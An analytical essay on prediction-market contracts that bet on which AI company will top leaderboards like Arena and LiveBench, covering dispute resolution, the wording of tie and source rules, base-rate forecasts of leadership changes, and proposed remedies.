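Disputes are a small part of Polymarket's business, but The Defiant counts more than 1,150 of them. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events at about $972 million. That figure includes all trading on those events, and most of it may have happened before anyone raised a dispute, so the amount that depended on UMA's votes may be much smaller. Wen, Zhou and Huang also tested whether language models with web access could reach the same decisions as UMA's voters.

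According to The Defiant's summary, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed contracts. A wallet is an account that holds tokens, and one person can have several. At least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the disputed contract.

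The last figure is the most serious, but it doesn't show how often such a voter changed the result. That depends partly on how many tokens the voter held, since one of the ten largest wallets could matter far more than someone with a few tokens. Having a Polymarket account isn't a conflict of interest in itself, and people who use the site are the most likely to understand its rules. But UMA's voters can apparently do something close to betting on their own verdict, which a court wouldn't let a juror do. A trader known as Domer told CryptoSlate that the pool of voters had shrunk to a small circle whose incentives often match those of the people raising disputes.

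Many disputes are about the meaning of a word. DL News describes one about whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, counted as a suit. In another, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's own US platform would launch before the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). When the company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, traders disagreed about whether it was "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote.

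None of the disputes in these accounts involves a contract on the best AI model. The monthly contracts probably avoid disputes because they depend on what a public table shows at noon, and the rules rank the tie-breakers in advance. The payout also doesn't depend on whether Arena's ranking was right. If Arena removed the winning model in January, a payout based on the 31 December table would still stand.

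A contract is more likely to cause a dispute if ties count as wins. *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* pays "Yes" for any company whose model reaches first rank during the contract, even in a tie. It uses the Rank column without style control. That column now gives every model a different number, so on a plain reading only the top model qualifies. But Arena also treats models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, as those of Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder did in November's default table. If the same happened in the table without style control, people who bet on Meta could argue that Arena considered the two models tied.

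## Questions about the leader at the end of 2026

On 27 September 2026, traders on Polymarket gave Anthropic a 75% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the year. Humphries (2026), in *Best AI Model Odds*, put OpenAI at 9%, which left about 16% for Google and everyone else. Three days later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered Arena's leaderboard in first place.

The traders' forecast was reasonable, since Anthropic had won the previous seven monthly contracts. Forecasts for next week depend mostly on models already on the leaderboard, while forecasts for three months ahead depend mostly on unreleased models, whose quality only their developers know.

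### Two contracts for 31 December

Polymarket's year-end contract uses the same leaderboard, style setting and check time as its monthly contract for December. The market seems to be small, with 89 traders and about $10,000 in volume according to an undated count published with Polymarket's rules.

An essay in Asterisk (2026) compared trading volume with accuracy on Polymarket and Kalshi, and found that contracts with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. Thin trading is therefore a warning sign for a year-end contract. The essay also argues that contracts on the best AI of the week are too short to help anyone make a decision, and that Arena isn't a credible measure because it relies on votes. Its author runs a company that produces AI forecasts, a rival product, but the point about short contracts is hard to dispute.

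Kalshi settles its year-end contract on the best coding model using LiveBench, a set of benchmark tests, rather than votes. The company with the highest Coding Average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December wins. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), this average combines tests of writing and completing code, and LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't rely on memorized answers.

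Kalshi's contract terms, *CODINGMODEL*, exclude revisions made after the contract expires, so if LiveBench corrects a mistake in January, the payout won't change. Earlier revisions count, so LiveBench could change the leader in December by replacing some coding questions, even if no company released a new model.

Kalshi lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. If any other company wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. In late August, Claude Fable 5 led LiveBench's coding ranking with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94. Abacus.AI, which Kalshi doesn't list, was fifth with 82.47. It had taken Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and raised its score by about a point with further training. Any company could do the same with a strong open model released late in the year.

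The table shows how forecasts for this contract changed during 2026. The March figures come from Octagon AI, which publishes its own forecasts alongside the market's, and the June prices come from Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*.

| Forecast | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi prices, March | 49% | 28% | 11% |
| Octagon AI's own model, March | 37.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
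| Kalshi prices, June | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Kalshi price, late August | about 60% | – | – |
| Panel of eight (median), late August | 35.0% | 36.7% | – |

商傳媒 describes the panel as eight experts from different fields but doesn't name any of them. It also calls the group an "AI評審團", which can mean either a jury on AI or a jury of AI models, so the experts may have been chatbots. Because the panel has no named members and no record of past forecasts, its 35% is a weak reason to reject the market's 60%.

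The panel's reasoning is easier to judge. Seven of its eight members thought the outcome depended most on whether OpenAI would add a model from its Codex coding line to the GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI already held four of the top six places, and a new release needed to gain only about two points to take the lead. The panel also gave an unlisted company a 9.5% chance. If that was right, a set of one "Yes" share in each of the nine listed companies was worth 90.5 cents on average. In June, the shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone had cost 99 cents in total.

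Even the headline question can mislead traders. Prediction Hunt, a price-comparison site, matched Kalshi's LiveBench contract with a Polymarket contract that uses Arena, and presented the 22.5% price difference as a possible trading opportunity. But one company can lead on coding tests while another leads on votes, so a trader who took opposite sides of the two contracts could lose both bets.

### From 8% to 70% in 16 days

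Google's chance of having the best model at the end of October was 8% on 27 September, according to Humphries, and 70% on 13 October, according to 商傳媒. Google won, so a share bought for 8 cents paid $1.

Argon almost certainly caused the change. Google released it to selected users on 30 September, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard the same day. It entered 16 points ahead of the previous leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to 杨.

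The low price in September was reasonable given what outsiders knew. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google hadn't released a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months. 商傳媒 had reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because it was missing Google's internal performance targets. Kalshi bans trading by anyone with important non-public information about the ranking, which presumably covers staff who know when a model will come out. If those staff obey the rule, Kalshi's prices for a distant date don't reflect some of the most useful information.

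Argon's listing also came within hours of changing September's result. Arena's changelog dates the listing to 30 September, the day of the September check, but Anthropic won that month, so Argon probably appeared in the table after noon Eastern Time.

On 13 October, with 18 days left, Google led by 16 points, but traders still gave it a 30% chance of losing first place. They gave Anthropic a 23% chance of winning, and Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released Muse Wonder. Their caution about Google seems reasonable, because another leading model did arrive just before the check, though it was Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon. If an equally strong Claude model had come out that week, Anthropic could have won.

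### A base rate from two changes

One way to forecast the year-end leader is to ask how often the lead has changed in the past. The 15 Polymarket results that DeFi Rate lists give 14 steps from one month to the next, and the winning company changed in two of them. The monthly rate is therefore

2 / 14 = 14.3%

If the risk is the same every month, the chance that a company keeps the lead for three months in a row is

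(12 / 14)³ = 63%

A company can also lose the lead and regain it. If Google and Anthropic were the only contenders and the lead passed between them at this rate, the current leader would be in front three months later with a chance of

(1 + (1 − 2 × 2/14)³) / 2 = 68%

A single result can change these figures a lot. At the end of September, a forecaster would have counted one change in 13 steps and given Anthropic a 79% chance of keeping the lead until the end of December, close to Polymarket's 75%. One month later, the forecaster would have counted a second change, so the same method would have given 63% for any three-month period.

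With two changes of leader in 14 months, the standard 95% interval for the monthly rate of change is about 2% to 43%. The chance of keeping the lead for three months could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 95%. The 63% estimate is still a useful starting point and a reason not to treat a current leader as nearly certain to lead in three months, but it is too imprecise to show whether a price of 55% or 75% is too high.

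The assumption of constant risk is a bigger problem, because the lead changes when somebody releases a strong model. Suppose a leader has a 2% chance of losing its place in a quiet month and a 75% chance in a month when its main rival launches a new flagship. If one month in six has such a launch, the average risk is

(5 × 2% + 75%) / 6 = 14.2%

which is almost the same as the observed rate. But over three quiet months the leader keeps first place with a chance of 94%, and over three months that include a launch, with a chance of only 24%. A forecaster who knows whether a launch is coming should almost never say 63%.

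Google's releases in 2026 were about as unevenly spaced as in this example. After more than seven months without a model above the Flash class, it launched Argon, Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon within seven weeks. For December, the base rate puts Google's chance of keeping its late-November lead at about 86%. Google's three models near the top are a reason to raise that estimate, since a rival has to beat all of them. A reason to lower it is that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, joined Arena's coding index on 19 November and could still enter the text leaderboard.

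Month-end results also miss short leads. Arena listed xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro the next day. The thinking version of Grok 4.1 later had 1475 points, compared with 1452 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader on 10 November. xAI therefore probably led for about a day in a month that Google won. Short leads earlier in the year don't affect a contract that checks one hour on 31 December, but they matter a lot for the Kalshi contract in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, which pays out on every company that reaches first place at any time in 2026. Undated prices put OpenAI at 51%, Meta at 28% and xAI at 23%.

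### Forecasts a year ahead

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has posted several questions about which organization will lead Arena on a date months away. One of them, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), opened in December 2024, when OpenAI led with a version of ChatGPT-4o. By the time it closed in November 2025, Google was first.

Good Judgment Open then repeated the question with later dates. In December 2025, its forecasters gave Google a 52% chance of leading on 22 May 2026 and Anthropic 13%. Anthropic very probably led that day, since it won Polymarket's contracts at the end of both April and May. In January 2026, the forecasters gave Google a 41% chance of leading on 13 November 2026 and Anthropic 13%, and Google led that day. Two outcomes are too few to judge the forecasters, but they were right not to give the favorite much more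 than a 50% chance.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has looser questions. *Thinking Machines to top Chatbot Arena by EOY 2026?* requires only that a model from Thinking Machines, a young AI company, "reaches the top" of the leaderboard. The criteria don't name a table, a style setting or a rule for ties. Users gave it about a 7% chance, so these gaps will probably never matter, but if a model led only one version of the table for a day, users would argue about whether that counted.

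*What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), about the end of 2025, was to settle at midnight on 31 December, New York time, which could mean the start or the end of that day. *What organization will have the top OPEN model on the Text leaderboard* has more precise rules. It uses the order on the page at the deadline, and if Arena's filter for open models is missing, any model whose license isn't marked as proprietary counts as open.

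### What can change while a question is open

Good Judgment Open added a note to its question about 22 May 2026 four days after opening it, specifying that the text leaderboard would decide the result, because Arena had changed the layout of its site. A later version, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), closed one week after that question but used the "Rank" column instead of "Rank (UB)". Its background was already out of date when it opened on 11 February. It described the ranking of 5 February, with Gemini 3 Pro first, but Arena had listed Claude Opus 4.6, which won that month's Kalshi contract, on 6 February.

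The web address in Kalshi's contract on Arena's text leaderboard isn't binding, and Kalshi can clarify it at any time, so the terms allow for the site moving. The contract does bind Kalshi to the source name it gives, LMSYS, which is outdated.

A change in the default view is harder to notice than a new name. Good Judgment Open's rules specify the leaderboard and the column but not the style setting. Arena's main table had no style control when the first question opened in December 2024, but the default had changed by the time the question closed. Google seems to have led both versions that autumn, so the result was the same. The answer to a question covering August 2025, when GPT-5 led only the version with style control, could have depended on which version the organizer used.

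Arena also changes how it calculates scores. In January 2026, it applied its vote filters more consistently. This hardly changed the rankings, but models with few votes, which usually include new leaders, could move further. In May, it began counting votes from direct chats and said it would add older votes of this kind over the following month, so the scores of existing models could shift slightly. Publishers of benchmark rankings also retire tests, as Artificial Analysis did several times in 2026.

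Models can also become unavailable. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls. Polymarket traders could bet on whether it would return for US customers by 15 June, and Polymarket Explorer recorded an 85% chance that it wouldn't. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with new safety filters, which also blocked some harmless coding requests.

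Fable 5 kept its name after the suspension but behaved slightly differently. On 12 July, Arena recalculated its scores on four leaderboards, including the one for code, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The text leaderboard wasn't one of them, so Fable 5's score there apparently combines votes from before and after the change. If the leading model were suspended on 30 December, the payout could depend on whether Arena removed its row before noon on 31 December.

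Names can also move from one model to another. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image model, grok-imagine-image, and gave the undated name to the latest version. A contract on "grok-imagine-image" open at the time would have needed a ruling on which version it covered.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to archive a dated copy of the page at the check time. The copy proves what the table showed and leaves the original question unchanged. Kalshi's rule against later revisions has much the same effect. But a copy also preserves any errors on the page, and it doesn't help if people disagree about which table to use. Every question about a leaderboard should have one, because making it takes almost no effort.

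In Manifold's question about the end of 2025, organizations that tie are joint winners, which reflects a close finish more accurately than breaking the tie alphabetically. But a tie is hard to define. Arena's raw ranks would almost never produce one, and treating overlapping intervals as ties would produce too many. A rule that allows joint winners therefore needs its own test for a tie, based on the margin of error of the difference between two scores.

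A minimum margin uses such a test to decide whether there is a winner. For the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 treated Carbon and Argon as joint leaders because they were only four points apart. If the winner had to lead by at least 10 points, a question about the best model would have had no winner that week, but a question about the best company would have settled on Google, because Carbon was 15 points ahead of Muse Wonder, the top model from another company.

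The rule would still have a sharp boundary, since a lead of 9.9 points would fail and one of 10.1 would pass. But a mistake there would be less serious, because the choice would be between "Google" and "no clear leader". Without the rule, it could be between "Google" and "Meta". However, the question would often have no winner, which would be accurate but frustrating for people who wanted a name.

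A question that uses several rankings comes closer to what most people mean by the best model. In August 2026, Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with Claude Opus 5, LiveBench's coding ranking with Fable 5, and Arena's table without style control with Opus 5 at its maximum effort. A question asking which company led at least two of the three would have had a clear answer, and that answer would have meant more than first place on any one of them. If the question had asked which model led at least two, the answer would have depended on whether the two Opus 5 entries counted as the same model.

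More sources also mean more things that can change. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of changing enough during the year to need a ruling, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The list of sources also has to be complete. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard", such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. That wording doesn't clearly exclude Baidu's first place in Arena's small French category in December 2025, though few people would accept it as the predicted event.

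Questions about score levels can be settled without deciding which model leads. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* reproduces a Polymarket contract that covers five levels, and its *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* reproduces another that pays out on the first company to reach 1550. Both use the table without style control, where Carbon had 1539 points on 24 November. In the default table, the top score had risen by about 74 points in a year, or 6 a month. At that pace a model would reach 1550 in January, but one release can add more than two months' progress in a day, as Argon did.

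Manifold has a similar question, *Any LMArena model breaks 1600 Elo by 2027?*, with unusually thorough rules. If Arena moves or changes its name, the question applies to the new site. If Arena stops using this kind of score, the answer is no. A score that Arena still marks as preliminary counts, so a lucky score in a model's first days could be enough for a yes.

Whether the top score has reached a fixed level, such as 1550 or 1600, is easy to check, but the answer depends on a baseline that Arena can shift. Adding 100 points to every score would settle every open question about those levels without changing the order of the models. A forecaster can also be right about the level without knowing which company will be first on 31 December.
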